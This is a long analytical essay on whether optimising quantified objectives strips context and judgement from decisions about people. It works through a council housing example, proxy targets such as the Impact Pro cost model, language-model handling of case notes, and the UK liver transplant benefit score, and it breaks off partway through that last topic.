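# Does optimising a quantified objective necessarily remove context and qualitative judgement from decisions about people?

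## The claim and the argument for it

Optimising a quantified objective means choosing whichever option scores best on a number fixed in advance. Delivery firms plan routes this way. Institutions also use the method to make decisions about people, usually with a statistical model that predicts what each person will do or what will happen to them. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2020) lists lending and hiring among the fields where such decisions were already common, and pretrial detention, child maltreatment screening and welfare eligibility among those where they were spreading. Critics object that the method necessarily removes the circumstances of the case and the judgement of the people who know it. Whether something is lost is a separate question from whether the loss is unavoidable or wrong.

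### One flat, two applicants

Suppose a council has one supported flat to let, which comes with regular visits from a support worker. Irene and Colin have applied. A caseworker has filled in the same form for each, covering age, diagnoses, nights without a home, arrests and recent emergency admissions to hospital. A computer turns each form into a vulnerability score, and both scores are 64. Colin applied nine days earlier, so he gets the flat.

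Irene has had only one emergency admission because her sister, a retired nurse, visits the hostel every morning and notices when Irene stops taking her tablets. The sister is moving abroad next month. The caseworker knows all this, but the form has no box for it.

The *record* is the set of recorded facts about an applicant that the council's procedure can use, which machine learning practitioners call "features". The *target variable* is the measurable outcome that the council's statisticians trained their model to predict, in this case an emergency admission within twelve months. A score of 64 means that the model estimates a 64 per cent chance of admission for an applicant with that record who does not get a flat. The *objective* is the quantity that the procedure is meant to maximise or minimise, here the number of flats that go to people who would otherwise have been admitted to hospital.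 The *decision rule* turns scores into a letting by giving the flat to the applicant with the highest score, or to whoever applied first if scores are tied.

Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum (2023), in *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments*, describe optimisation in terms of decision variables, objectives and constraints. The council's decision variable is who gets the flat, and its constraint is that there is only one. Constraints can also reflect values. A council might require that a ground-floor flat go to someone who cannot climb stairs, whatever the scores.

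In the notation of Mitchell and colleagues, let $v_i$ be the recorded facts about person $i$, and let $y_i$ be the outcome, which is 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not. Nobody knows $y_i$ at the time of the decision. The model supplies a score $s_i = \psi(v_i)$, which estimates the probability that $y_i = 1$ for someone with that record, and the decision depends only on the score, typically "yes" when $s_i$ reaches some threshold $c$. (The council's ranking works the same way, except that the threshold is wherever the flats run out and the date settles ties.) Two people with the same record must then get the same decision, because nothing else about them enters the calculation, and so must two people with different records but the same score. Distinctions between people can therefore be lost both when facts are recorded and when the record is converted to a score.

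*Context* here means facts about a case or its setting that change what other facts mean or how much they should count. Irene's sister changes what "one admission" means. For Colin it is a sign of fairly good health, and for Irene it is a sign that someone has been looking after her. *Culture in the Code* (Schmer-Galunder, 2026) retells an example from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, in which a rapid contraction of an eyelid may be a twitch, a wink or a parody of a wink, and you can't tell which from a description of the muscle movement. Context can also change a fact's weight without changing its meaning. If a lender learns that a borrower's husband had just died when she missed a payment, she still missed it, but many people would hold it against her less. Many US states apply a similar idea in their car insurance laws, according to *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter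 of an online textbook on fairness in machine learning.

*Qualitative judgement* is an assessment that someone reaches by weighing the reasons in a case, without a fixed formula. The caseworker uses it to conclude that Irene should come first. Critics usually mention context and judgement together, but either can occur without the other. The council could add a question about carers who are about to leave, which would put that context in the record without anyone exercising judgement. A psychiatrist could also read only the two completed forms and still judge that Irene should come first. The psychologist Paul Meehl set up his comparisons in this second way. As Recht (2025) explains in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, Meehl assumed in his 1954 book on clinical and statistical prediction that the clinician and the formula had the same data, and asked which combined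 it better.

The caseworker has *discretion* if the council lets her choose between applicants using her own judgement. An *override* is her replacing a result the rule or model has already produced.

### Quantifying, applying a rule, optimising, automating

People who complain about "the algorithm" tend to treat these four practices as one, even though an objection to one may not apply to the others.

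Quantifying means expressing something as a number or a grade. In *The Limits of Data*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen gives the example of student essays, which each get several paragraphs of written comments and a letter grade. The grade quantifies the work, but a teacher arrives at it by judgement, without using a formula or a computer or maximising anything.

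A fixed rule can be applied without measuring anything. A clerk at a housing authority can put veterans ahead of everyone else using a paper list. Other fixed rules contain a number, such as the voting age of 18, but a legislature picks 18 because any official can check a person's age, not because 18 scored highest on a measured objective. Recht, following Meehl, calls any step-by-step procedure of this kind a mechanical rule and reserves "actuarial" for those based on how often things happened in the past. A tax credit with an income threshold is mechanical, but it involves no prediction about anyone.

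Optimising does require a quantity, by definition. It requires neither a fixed rule nor a machine. Tell a housing manager to keep hospital admissions among applicants as low as possible, leave the method to her, and she will be optimising with a telephone and her own hunches. Statistical rules are older than computers too. In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess gave Illinois prisoners a point for each of 21 factors, such as having held a job before, and added up the points to predict who would keep out of trouble on parole. (Every factor counted the same, so Burgess was not searching for the best weights, and the score is an optimised rule only in a loose sense.)

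Software can automate a decision without optimising an objective. For example, an employer's software might reject every applicant who lacks a required licence, applying a rule that people wrote. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* distinguishes this from two other kinds of automation. In one, software is trained to imitate human decisions, such as teachers' marks for essays. In the other, which it calls predictive optimisation, the rule comes from a model trained to predict an individual's future outcome.

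One story from the same chapter shows why the sorting matters. A US state used an automated system to decide who qualified for a paid caregiver. On the form's field for foot problems, an assessor entered that one person had none, because the person was an amputee. Context was plainly lost, but the chapter presents this as a hazard of automating rules that people had written by hand. The same thing could happen without an objective function, so the story is not yet a case against optimising.

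### The argument in six premises

Critics seldom set their argument out in steps. Put together from what they write, it runs like this:

1. The procedure describes every case in the same recorded categories.
2. Its designers replace the goal with something they can measure.
3. They put all considerations on one scale.
4. They choose the rule by its average result.
5. What these steps remove bears on how the institution should treat the person.
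6. Nothing that the institution adds afterwards restores it.

The conclusion is that optimising a quantified objective necessarily removes context and qualitative judgement from decisions about people, and wrongs them by doing so.

The council has to compare Irene with everyone else on the list, so everyone gets the same form. Nguyen describes this as a trade-off in which an institution gains data that is easy to share and combine but becomes less sensitive to context. On this view, adding a box for free-text notes makes little difference. Nguyen's university has one in its grading database, but hardly any of what teachers write there reaches the senior people who see the averages.

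The council's goal is presumably to house whoever would fare worst without the flat. It cannot observe this directly, so it uses hospital admissions as a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for the goal. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of pretrial release, where the outcomes of interest are typically arrest and failure to appear in court, though a human decision-maker may also consider the defendant's well-being or who depends on the defendant for care.

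The council might try to do better by counting loneliness and the risk of violence alongside admissions. To rank the applicants, it would then have to decide how much loneliness is equivalent to one admission. Comparing different things on a common metric is called *commensuration*. Laufer and colleagues treat it as an ordinary part of building an objective, because when several goals matter, someone has to weigh their relative importance and combine them. The result is usually what Mitchell and colleagues call a scalar utility function, a single number that depends only on the decisions and the outcomes.

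The premise about averages concerns how the council picks its scoring rule in the first place. It will prefer the rule that does best across all applicants, and in that total Irene is one case among many. Mitchell and colleagues find three assumptions in this way of evaluating decisions:

- Each decision counts separately, as if refusing one member of a family a loan had no effect on whether another could repay theirs.
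- Everyone counts symmetrically, as if it did the same harm to refuse a loan for an education as to refuse one for a holiday home.
- The decisions count as a single batch, with no allowance for people who change their behaviour in response.

Recht adds that the choice of metric already fixes which decision procedure will come out best, an effect he calls metrical determinism.

Premise 5 is the moral one. Every description leaves things out, and usually nobody minds that, for example, the form omits the colour of Irene's coat. The critic has to show that the omitted information is a reason, something that bears on what the council owes her. The sister's departure seems to be such a reason, but much of what the caseworker knows does not, such as the fact that Irene is better company than Colin.

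Premise 6 covers every repair an institution might try, including adding a question to the form, requiring equal error rates across groups, and allowing appeals or overrides. Some institutions do not allow overrides. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that assessors in Australia's aged-care system cannot change an automated result even when they judge it clinically inappropriate. The premise implies that letting these assessors change the result would still not restore what the earlier steps removed.

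If any one of premises 1 to 4 is true, optimisation removes some context or judgement. Premise 5 is that this loss gives people grounds for complaint, so somebody who rejects only that premise thinks that optimisation removes context and that this is fine. Premise 6 is that the loss is permanent, and somebody who rejects only that one thinks the council should fix a design fault.

### Where context goes missing, and how strong "necessarily" is

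Irene could lose out because context is missing at any of three points. In the original case, it is missing from the *input*, because the form has no question about her sister. If the form did cover carers and the model raised Irene's predicted risk accordingly, context could still be missing from the *aim*, because the objective counts only admissions and Irene may dread being alone all day far more than hospital. Even if the record and the objective were as good as anyone knew how to make them, the caseworker might hear on the morning of the letting that the sister had already gone. If the computed result were binding, context would then be missing from the *final decision*.

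The uniform categories in premise 1 concern the input to a decision. Measurable stand-ins and single scales concern the objective, while averages and failed repairs mostly concern the final decision. Fixing one of these may not fix the others. For example, a longer form does not broaden a narrow objective, and a richer objective does not help a caseworker who lacks the power to act on what they learn in a phone call.

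"Necessarily" is just as slippery, and critics use it for claims of very different strength.

If the claim is a logical one, it means that optimising by its nature removes context, whatever the record contains and however the designers write the objective. A single coherent counterexample, even an imaginary one, would refute it.

A weaker claim is that context will always go missing from any records and institutions that could actually exist, because staff time and money are limited and thousands of people have to be compared. Nguyen argues at this strength, about data as actual institutions gather it when they have to keep costs down and cover very large numbers of people. Answering this claim would take a working housing office that kept and used perfect files on people like Irene, rather than an imaginary file.

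The weakest claim is that optimising a quantified objective, as commonly practised, usually removes context and qualitative judgement. A few exceptions would not refute this claim, and testing it requires looking at many cases. It is easy to collect evidence for this tendency and then present the conclusion as logically necessary.

### Who makes the argument and who resists it

The critique is older than machine learning. In 1942 the psychologist Gordon Allport, whom Recht quotes, denied that a particular delinquent from a broken home has an 80 per cent chance of reoffending just because 80 per cent of such delinquents reoffend. Psychological causation, he wrote, is "always personal and never actuarial". Nguyen draws on later historians and sociologists of measurement. Schmer-Galunder applies anthropology to AI systems. She objects to "thin" optimisation for behavioural proxies stripped of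 context, and contrasts it with the "thick" description that an ethnographer produces after living with people for a year or more. Laufer and colleagues make the milder objection that an optimised result should not be treated as its own justification, and they suggest ways to curb the harms of optimisation used wrongly.

The critique also appeals to many people outside the academic dispute. Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026), in *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, gave 777 people in the United States one of four scenarios each: a medical insurance premium, a job application, a prison sentence or a mortgage. In three of the four, participants significantly preferred a human decision-maker to an automated one, citing contextual understanding and factors that can't be quantified. They also credited automated systems with efficiency and a kind of objectivity in structured tasks.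 The survey is evidence of what people want, but not of whether human decision-makers provide it.

On the other side, the epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill replied in 1952 to doctors who said that every patient is unique. He asked how, if that were so, past patients could be any guide to treating the next one. The objection would undermine clinical judgement as well as statistics. Meehl granted that a clinician may notice something a table misses, such as that a professor who goes to the cinema on 90 per cent of Fridays has just broken a leg. But he insisted on counting how often clinicians are right when they claim to see such exceptions.

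The legal scholar Frederick Schauer doubts that "treating someone as an individual" is a real alternative. An insurer that puts a recorder in your car learns about your driving only by comparing it with other people's. Stephen Downes, replying to Nguyen, argues that the trade-off between portability and context applies only to data aggregated from many people in many settings, and that anyone who studies a specific person in a specific setting regains the context.

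Some defenders think explicit objectives improve on what they replace. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* discusses work by Rebecca Johnson and Simone Zhang on how US housing authorities set priorities by deliberation. The authorities ranked veterans above households with especially heavy rent burdens and rarely explained why, although helping those households seems closer to the scheme's basic purpose. To build a predictive model, the same officials would have had to agree on a target and state it.

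## What is lost when a person is described by data

Premise 1 is that an optimising procedure describes every case in the same recorded categories. The council's form clearly does this. It is less obvious that such a description must lose context, or that it still does when the record includes pages of machine-readable prose.

### Data for strangers

Nguyen's argument in *The Limits of Data* begins with the reader. He takes from the historian Theodore Porter the idea that information is communication between people who don't know each other and so have no personal basis for understanding. A student's marks have to make sense to a dean who has never met her and to an employer in another city. The rest follows in steps:

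1. Many people in different places enter the data and many others use it, so an entry has to mean about the same thing to all of them.
2. The categories therefore have to be stable across contexts, and simple enough that anyone with a given training would fill them in the same way.
3. An assessment that depends on knowing the person or the place fails this test, because a stranger could not repeat it.
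4. Whoever designs the data collection leaves such assessments out, or replaces them with something that a stranger could repeat.

This is where the trade-off between portability and context comes from.

When Nguyen comments on a student's essay, he can judge it by what the student was attempting. He looks for originality if the paper tries to be original, rigour if it tries to explain Aristotle, and good prose if the student hopes to be a journalist. If one student hands in a bold essay that collapses halfway through, and another hands in a careful summary of Aristotle with no ideas of her own, both might get a B. Only the comments would show which student was which. But a law school with thousands of applicants can average the grades, whereas it can do almost nothing with the comments.

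The letter is short, which a longer report could fix, but the comments are limited in a different way. They draw on hours of conversation between teacher and student, so some of them would be unclear to the law school, which had no part in those conversations.

Expressing something as a number does not necessarily remove its context. One of Nguyen's historical examples is the *hide*, an old measure of land equal to whatever would support an average family. To count hides, an assessor had to know the soil, the fish in the river, the deer in the woods and how all of it would fare in a drought. A family deciding where to settle would learn more from a count of hides than from a count of acres. But as societies centralised, they tended to switch to acres, losing this context because distant officials could not check a count of hides.

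Categories also reflect what their makers cared about. Nguyen cites Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star's study of the International Classification of Diseases, which has separate entries for falls from a chair, a wheelchair, a bed and a commode, but puts falls from trees, haystacks and embankments under "other". The council's form may be just as uneven, with an exact count of arrests and no line for carers.

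Nguyen treats the loss of context as a matter of degree. Specialists in forensic medicine can keep more context in data meant for each other than in data meant for the public, because they share a technical background.

### Why institutions accept the loss

People who run institutions often know that their forms are crude. Porter (2020), in *Trust in Numbers*, first published in 1995, argues that officials turn to numbers when other people distrust their judgement. The more usual explanation is that numbers did so well in the natural sciences. In an interview, Triple Canopy's *The Greatest Number*, he says that the authority to depart from the rules is a form of power, and that accountants and public engineers often lacked the credibility to do it. Nineteenth-century British actuaries were more secure, and successfully resisted outside pressure to spell out the criteria behind their decisions.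 The pattern holds even in physics, according to a review of the book, Issues in Science and Technology's *In Numbers We Trust*. Leading researchers in high-energy physics rely heavily on a nuanced sense of which colleagues to believe, and leave much of the disciplined technical work to people of lower status.

Nguyen adds a case from the sociologist Jennifer Lena. The US Congress, worried about nepotism at the National Endowment for the Arts, pushed the agency to justify its grants by ticket sales, which anyone can understand, rather than by the opinions of people who knew the art form.

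If Porter is right, the council has a motive for using its form that is unrelated to accuracy. It can show Colin two scores and two dates. If the caseworker had instead given Irene the flat because of something she knew about a sister, Colin might reasonably wonder whether the caseworker just liked Irene better. *The Bondage of Data Tyranny*, a reply to Nguyen in Issues in Science and Technology, gives a less suspicious motive: the law needs some shared thresholds to treat citizens equally. Both motives remain when data gets cheaper or richer, so a council that could record the sister might still decline to take her into account.

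Porter's thesis also poses a problem for the critic, because it makes the loss depend on how much people trust officials, which varies a good deal between places and professions. Nguyen grants that trusting local experts can allow corruption.

### Choices buried in the record

Numbers also make omissions hard to notice. In *Objectivity Laundering*, an excerpt from the 2026 book *The Score*, Nguyen describes how somebody makes a value judgement and then covers it with so much exact calculation that the result looks like fact. In 1948, for example, a cost-benefit analysis for the US National Park Service valued a visitor's enjoyment at 12.5 cents a day. Even if every later sum was correct, the total still depended on that figure, which somebody had simply chosen.

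His wine example is closer to premise 1. Professional tasters deliberately score wines without food to make the scores repeatable, because a wine that is superb with roast chicken may be only decent with fried chicken and hard to taste next to a peppery steak. The scores therefore leave out how a wine goes with food, which is what many drinkers enjoy most, and you couldn't tell that from a bottle marked 93.

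Someone at the council must likewise have decided whether a night on a friend's sofa counts as a night without a home, but a score of 64 doesn't show what they decided. Porter similarly argues in *Our touching faith in numbers* that a count of Covid-19 deaths seems "basic and unfiltered", even though the rules for registering deaths varied between towns, counties and countries, and weekends could delay the recording.

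Concealment is easier to fix than loss. If the council published its definition of a homeless night, Irene could dispute it, but her sister would still be missing from the record.

Nguyen also says that large-scale data works well when the thing measured is stable between contexts, people can count it mechanically, and measuring it involves no value decision. Antibiotics meet these conditions, since they work on most human bodies regardless of place or culture, and a laboratory can check whether the bacteria have gone. Health in general does not meet them, because people differ in what they want from their bodies. An Olympic sprinter may accept pain in old age for a chance of a medal, while someone else mainly wants to walk without pain at 80, so "a healthy knee" means different things for the two of them. Nguyen therefore concedes that some descriptions in standard categories lose little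 or nothing of importance, which affects how strong premise 1 is.

### Stories leave things out too

Defenders of data reply that every description leaves things out. A caseworker who writes three paragraphs about Irene omits nearly everything about her. Real case notes are also much sparser than the word "narrative" suggests. *Synthetic Longitudinal Case Notes for Human Services* (2026) reports that practitioners expected authentic notes to have abbreviations, missing punctuation, short fragments and agency-specific wording, and to vary in detail from worker to worker. One said that dropped apostrophes are a sign of a human author, because caseworkers are busy. *The Accuracy Trap* (2026) points out that child welfare notes can serve as evidence in legal proceedings, so a careful worker probably writes them with a judge in mind. By Nguyen's own reasoning, writing for such a reader already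 makes the notes a little like data.

This reply would refute premise 1 if the premise meant only that data leaves things out. A better version of the premise is that the form's designers had to decide what to ask before they met anyone, while the caseworker can decide what to write after meeting Irene. The designers can easily add a question about departing carers once they have heard about the sister, but the next applicant will have a different complication.

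Whether a long enough form could close that gap depends on what context is. *Critique and Contribute*, a 2017 study of data scientists at work by Neff, Tanweer and colleagues, uses the computer scientist Paul Dourish's distinction between two views of context. On the *representational* view, context is a stable setting around an activity, and people can encode it with enough effort. On the *interactional* view, people settle what counts as context during the activity, so nobody can list it beforehand. If the interactional view is right, no fixed form can be guaranteed to cover everything relevant. This doesn't mean that every form misses something relevant about every person. For many applicants, nothing outside the form would change who should come first.

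Neff and colleagues also watched a team try to use electronic fare card data to find out whether public transport served different communities fairly. The data left out riders who paid cash, and the team realised that those riders might be poorer than the rest. Skilled people can often work out who is absent from their data, as this team did, but the team still could not learn from the cards where the cash riders had travelled.

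Downes is right that data about a single person can keep its context. A diabetic's glucose monitor may take thousands of readings, and a doctor who knows that the patient runs on Tuesdays can interpret the dips. The council, however, needs comparable facts about Irene and Colin to rank them, and about many earlier applicants to train its model. Downes also suggests collecting every type of data and looking for patterns instead of classes, which is closer to what language models now make possible.

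Counting can supply context that no single case contains. In *Stigmatizing and Positive Language in Birth Clinical Notes*, researchers used software to classify the wording of notes from hospital admissions for birth, and found that Black patients had higher odds of stigmatising language in their notes. A midwife who reads one note calling a patient uncooperative can't tell whether the word describes the patient or reflects a habit of the staff. The pattern across many notes makes a staff habit a more plausible explanation.

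### When the record is prose

Nguyen wrote in early 2024 that written comments do not aggregate. Language models have made that much less true, because they can turn thousands of notes, letters or interviews into summaries or scores. A person's record no longer has to be a short list of boxes on a form, and this is the most serious current reply to premise 1. Its success depends partly on whether the prose contains anything that the boxes lack.

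Optimising a quantified objective does remove context and qualitative judgement in one well-studied case. Wolfram (2025), in *Large language models predict cognition and education*, used a British study of people born in a single week of 1958, who at age 11 each wrote about 250 words imagining their lives at 25. A language model converted each essay into 1,536 numbers representing its meaning, and other software added several hundred measures of vocabulary, sentiment, readability and errors. Wolfram trained a combination of statistical models on these measures and tested them on people left out of the training. The essays accounted for 57 per cent of the differences between people in general cognitive ability at 11, and a set of 22 teacher assessments accounted for 62 per cent. Essays, teacher assessments and genetic data together accounted for 70 per cent, with the genetic data contributing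 very little. For the level of education people had reached by 33, the essays accounted for 26 per cent and the teacher assessments for 29 per cent, and adding the essays to the teacher assessments gained about seven points.

The same essays added little when used for a different purpose. In *No Transformer Beats Six Covariates*, Kua, Hasan and colleagues (2026) tried to predict which of 7,226 members of the same cohort would report probable depressive symptoms at 23. They scored each model by the chance that it would give a higher risk to a random person who later had symptoms than to a random person who did not, so 0.5 is guesswork. A simple formula using six recorded facts scored 0.737, while the best model using only the essay scored 0.670. Adding text scores to the formula did not detectably improve it, and the largest gain was about 0.005.

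Kua and colleagues also examined why the text predicted symptoms less well than the six facts did. The text scores partly reproduced those facts, which included sex and cognitive ability, and what remained after removing the overlap predicted symptoms little better than chance. Only about 98 people in the test group had symptoms, so the study could have missed a small real benefit. The largest language model was also small for 2026, at 32 billion parameters. Two of the six facts were teachers' ratings of how withdrawn or hostile a child was, so the facts predicted better partly because they already included the judgement of a teacher who knew the child.

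Hospital studies find modest gains from using written notes. In *Improving Hospital Risk Prediction with Knowledge-Augmented Multimodal EHR Modeling* (2025), adding physicians' notes to coded records improved a similar measure of accuracy by about 2.3 per cent for deaths and 3.0 per cent for readmissions. Readmission is close to what the council's model predicts, and the suggested reason for its larger gain is that notes mention behaviour and circumstances at discharge that the codes tend to miss. K and Thirukovalluru (2025), in *ClinStructor*, had a language model convert free-text notes into fixed questions and answers before predicting deaths in intensive care, and lost 2 to 3 per cent of accuracy compared with using the notes directly. This is about as direct a measurement as anyone has made of what is lost by putting notes into a fixed format, and the loss is small. In lending, Wu, Dong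 and colleagues (2025), in *Unleashing the power of text for credit default prediction*, found that loan officers' written assessments helped to predict who would default, and that versions rewritten by ChatGPT mostly served the lender better than the originals.

All these studies score the text by how well it predicts one outcome, which is a narrow test of context. *Towards accurate and reliable ICU outcome prediction* (2025) points out that a note can explain whether an abnormal laboratory result matters, given the patient's history, and the test is fair in that case. But suppose Irene's notes record that she dreads being alone. That may have no bearing on her chance of an emergency admission, and a model trained to predict admissions would then learn to ignore it, however well it could process the notes.

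### Whose words the model reads

Prose records its author's opinions along with the facts. *Efficient Detection of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records via In-Context Learning* cites a large study that found stigmatising language in 42.8 to 59.1 per cent of notes, depending on the type of note. For *Artificial Intolerance* (2026), researchers wrote neutral and stigmatising versions of controlled clinical vignettes. Some stigmatising versions cast doubt on the patient's account of their symptoms, and others blamed the patient for not following treatment. The wording skewed language models' decisions.

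Editing out the obvious cues to a person's gender does not fully hide it. *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters* (2026) tested models on letters for applicants to a US medical residency programme, with names and pronouns neutralised. The models could still classify the applicant's gender with up to 68 per cent accuracy, helped by words such as "emotional" and "humanitarian", which were more common in letters about women.

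A model can also add a slant that was not in the notes. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, used social workers' descriptions of 617 older people in London to make pairs of male and female versions that differed only in gender. Four models summarised them. Meta's Llama 3 showed no difference between the two versions on any measure, but Google's Gemma used the word "complex" 167 times in summaries of men and 105 times in summaries of women. In one pair of summaries, the man had gone into hospital with "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19", while the woman had "subsequent health complications".

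Rickman checked whether Gemma had invented the men's illnesses or dropped the women's, and found only 18 invented medical terms in about 1.6 million opportunities across all four models. Gemma was therefore mostly leaving out things that the social workers had written down, and a care manager who read only the summary would have missed them. Rickman ran small versions of Gemma and Llama 3, both from 2024, so the result is better evidence of how such a loss happens than of how often newer models cause it.

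Other results are mixed. *Discrimination by LLMs* (2025) reports clear bias by background, gender and age when models made decisions, but very little when they wrote summaries. *Whose Story Gets Told?* (2026), however, reports problems with summaries of life-story interviews. Models emphasised work for Black women and leisure for white women, and often underplayed emotionally important events. Larger models were not reliably better. An institution that wants to use a model in this way would have to test it on the institution's own notes.

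*Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models* (2026) provides one strong argument for giving a model more information about a person. All six models tested were biased when advising on students, and the bias by family income and class was strongest when they had minimal information about the student, because they had little besides the student's group to rely on.

### Unread and unwritten

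If the caseworker had mentioned Irene's sister in her notes but nobody had opened the file, the information would have gone unused, like the comments in Nguyen's grading system. Language models are better placed to fix this failure than any other. Caseworkers have trouble finding what they need in dense files, according to research reviewed in *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (Moon, Tamura and colleagues, 2026). The researchers worked with a large Canadian child welfare agency that was worried about keeping some families' cases open for too long. Each family had a plan with goals, such as a parent learning to control his anger, and the researchers used a language model to find the case notes relevant to those goals. The model could help to track progress, but it missed developments that take social work training to recognise, which is where practitioners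 would most have wanted help.

Replacing a formula with a language model does not by itself add context, because the model cannot take the sister into account if the caseworker never recorded her. In *Street-Level AI*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025) gave language models the questionnaire answers of homeless households in St. Louis and had them rank the households by priority. The rankings differed between runs, between models, and from the city's official scores. Whatever they could have done with a full case history, the models had only the answers to between 25 and 54 set questions, much as the council's software has only Irene's form.

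Asking staff to write more would help only up to a point, because it takes time and changes what they write. Moon and colleagues cite research in which child welfare workers who saw the flaws in a risk tool gamed the information they entered. If the council's caseworker knew that software would score her notes, she might well write that the sister's departure puts Irene "at high risk of admission", whether or not she believed it. She would then be producing data for a distant reader, under the pressures that Nguyen describes.

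The logical version of "necessarily" in premise 1 fails. A record loses relevant context only if it makes two people look alike whom the institution should treat differently, and using standard categories doesn't guarantee that such a pair exists. For context that somebody wrote down, only the weakest version holds. Institutions commonly ignore what is in their files, but they can increasingly avoid doing so, provided they watch for the bias that comes with prose. For context that nobody wrote down, the middle version holds up well. An office with thousands of applicants has to settle most of its questions in advance, and its staff will never have time to note everything else, so sooner or later the fact that should have decided a case will be one that nobody recorded, like Irene's sister.

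## Replacing a goal with something measurable

Even if the council had a complete record of Irene's life, including her sister, it would still rank her by her chance of an emergency admission, although supported housing has purposes other than keeping hospital beds free. Premise 2 is about this kind of substitution, where the designers of a procedure replace the institution's goal with something they can measure.

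### From a goal to a target variable

A model learns from past cases, so the council's statisticians need an outcome recorded in the same way for thousands of earlier applicants. They use emergency hospital admissions, because nobody recorded how badly those people's lives went without a flat. The goal "house whoever would fare worst" therefore becomes "predict who will be admitted within twelve months". The statisticians then weight each fact on the form by how much it improves that prediction, without having to consider the original goal again.

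*When is automated decision making legitimate?* calls an outcome chosen for its easily available data a target of convenience. Police forces, for example, use arrests as a stand-in for crime because nobody can observe all crime. A college that wants promising students might predict applicants' grades, which would favour those who take easy classes. Officials traditionally make rules by debating which criteria should count and by how much. With a trained model, they mostly debate which target to predict, and training picks the weights that predict it most accurately. People therefore still exercise some judgement, but only once, before they meet any applicants.

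Replacing a goal with a measurable target can go wrong in at least three ways, and each needs a different fix. First, the target can mismeasure the goal. A man who sleeps rough and distrusts doctors may be in a terrible state without ever going to hospital, so the council's model would give people like him low scores.

The objective can also omit things the institution cares about. The computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and his co-authors, writing about bail, used the term *omitted payoffs* for whatever a judge wants from the decision besides the outcome that the model predicts. Measuring the target better doesn't solve this problem. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, give the example of the first Covid-19 vaccines in the United States. Health workers were among the first to get them, partly because they were at high risk and partly because people thought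 they deserved it after months of putting themselves in danger. A ranking by predicted risk of death leaves out that second reason, however accurate the predictions are.

The remaining mistake is to treat risk as benefit. The council's objective counts flats that go to people who would otherwise have been admitted to hospital, not the admissions that the flats prevent. Suppose Colin has a heart condition, which a support worker can do little about, so a flat would lower his chance of admission from 64 to 60 per cent. Another applicant, Maureen, has a 50 per cent chance of admission because she forgets her insulin. With someone to remind her, her chance would fall to 15 per cent. A hundred flats for people like Colin would prevent about 4 admissions, and a hundred for people like Maureen would prevent about 35. Under the council's procedure, Colin would get a flat before Maureen because his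 risk is higher, even if all the probabilities were exactly right.

Kleinberg and other co-authors argued in an earlier paper that many policy problems need only a prediction. You can decide whether to carry an umbrella from a forecast alone, because the umbrella has no effect on the rain. Wang and colleagues reply that they have not found a real decision like this. The earlier paper's main example was hip and knee replacement, where a model would identify patients likely to die within a year of the operation, too soon to gain much from it. By the paper's own figures, not operating on the riskiest tenth of patients would avoid 10,512 futile operations but postpone 38,533 for people who would have survived the year. The model also predicts only death, so it can't show which patients would benefit greatly from a new knee and which would barely notice the difference.

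Help that people already receive adds to the confusion, because its effects are in the training data. One hospital model predicted a lower risk of readmission for patients with asthma. Their risk was lower because doctors tended to send them to intensive care, where they got better treatment. Help from Irene's sister has had the same effect on Irene's record.

### A health programme that predicted cost

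In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues published a study of Impact Pro, software sold by Optum that a US health system used to choose patients for "high-risk care management". Such programmes give extra attention to people with complicated illnesses, in the hope of treating them before they need the emergency room. According to Wang and colleagues, patients above the 97th percentile of predicted risk went straight into the programme, and those above the 55th were referred to their own doctor, who could consider them for it.

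The goal was to find people who needed care, and the target variable was how much their care would cost. Sick people cost more than healthy ones, but cost also depends on how much care a person can get. For example, two women might each have five chronic conditions. One has good insurance and a doctor she trusts, and her treatment costs $12,000 a year. The other can't get time off work for appointments, and hers costs $7,000. A model that predicted cost perfectly would rank the first woman far above the second.

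In the United States, Black patients cost less than white patients who are equally ill, because they have less access to care and more reason to distrust it. Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. They estimated that removing this gap would raise the Black share of those enrolled automatically from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The software predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so testing how well it predicted costs would not have revealed the gap.

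The researchers then worked with the developer on a target that combined health with cost, which cut their measure of the bias by 84 per cent on the developer's data. The new target used the same kind of records as the old one, so most of the harm had come from the choice of target. In 2023 Wang and colleagues still listed Impact Pro among the consequential systems in use, with cost as its target.

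*When is automated decision making legitimate?* suggests that the health system may simply have wanted to save money, which is a less charitable explanation than the usual one, that it chose its proxy carelessly. If so, cost was the goal all along and had not replaced another goal. The objection would then be to what the institution wanted, and a better proxy for need would be no use to managers who were not trying to meet it.

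### A liver score that counted five years

British transplant doctors tried to measure benefit directly. In 2013 NHS Blood and Transplant, the body that allocates donated organs in the UK, set up a working group to find the system with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joined it. Simulations, described in *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate*, compared three principles. Allocation by need favours whoever will die soonest without a transplant, and allocation by utility favours whoever will live longest with one. Allocation by benefit uses the difference:

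$$\text{benefit} = \text{expected survival with this liver} - \text{expected survival without it}$$

Allocating by benefit did best, and since March 2018 it has been used to decide who is offered most livers from brain-dead donors. The calculation, called the Transplant Benefit Score, uses 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor, according to *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* The scheme worked by its own standards. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* reports that in the first two years deaths on the waiting list fell, survival after joining the list rose, and survival after transplant did not fall.

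However, the score counts survival only up to five years, because its designers did not have longer-term data. For example, a 30-year-old who would live for two years without a transplant and 35 with one would gain 33 years. A 65-year-old who would live for six months without one and 12 years with one would gain 11.5. Under the five-year limit, these gains become 3 years and 4.5 years, so the older patient gets the liver.

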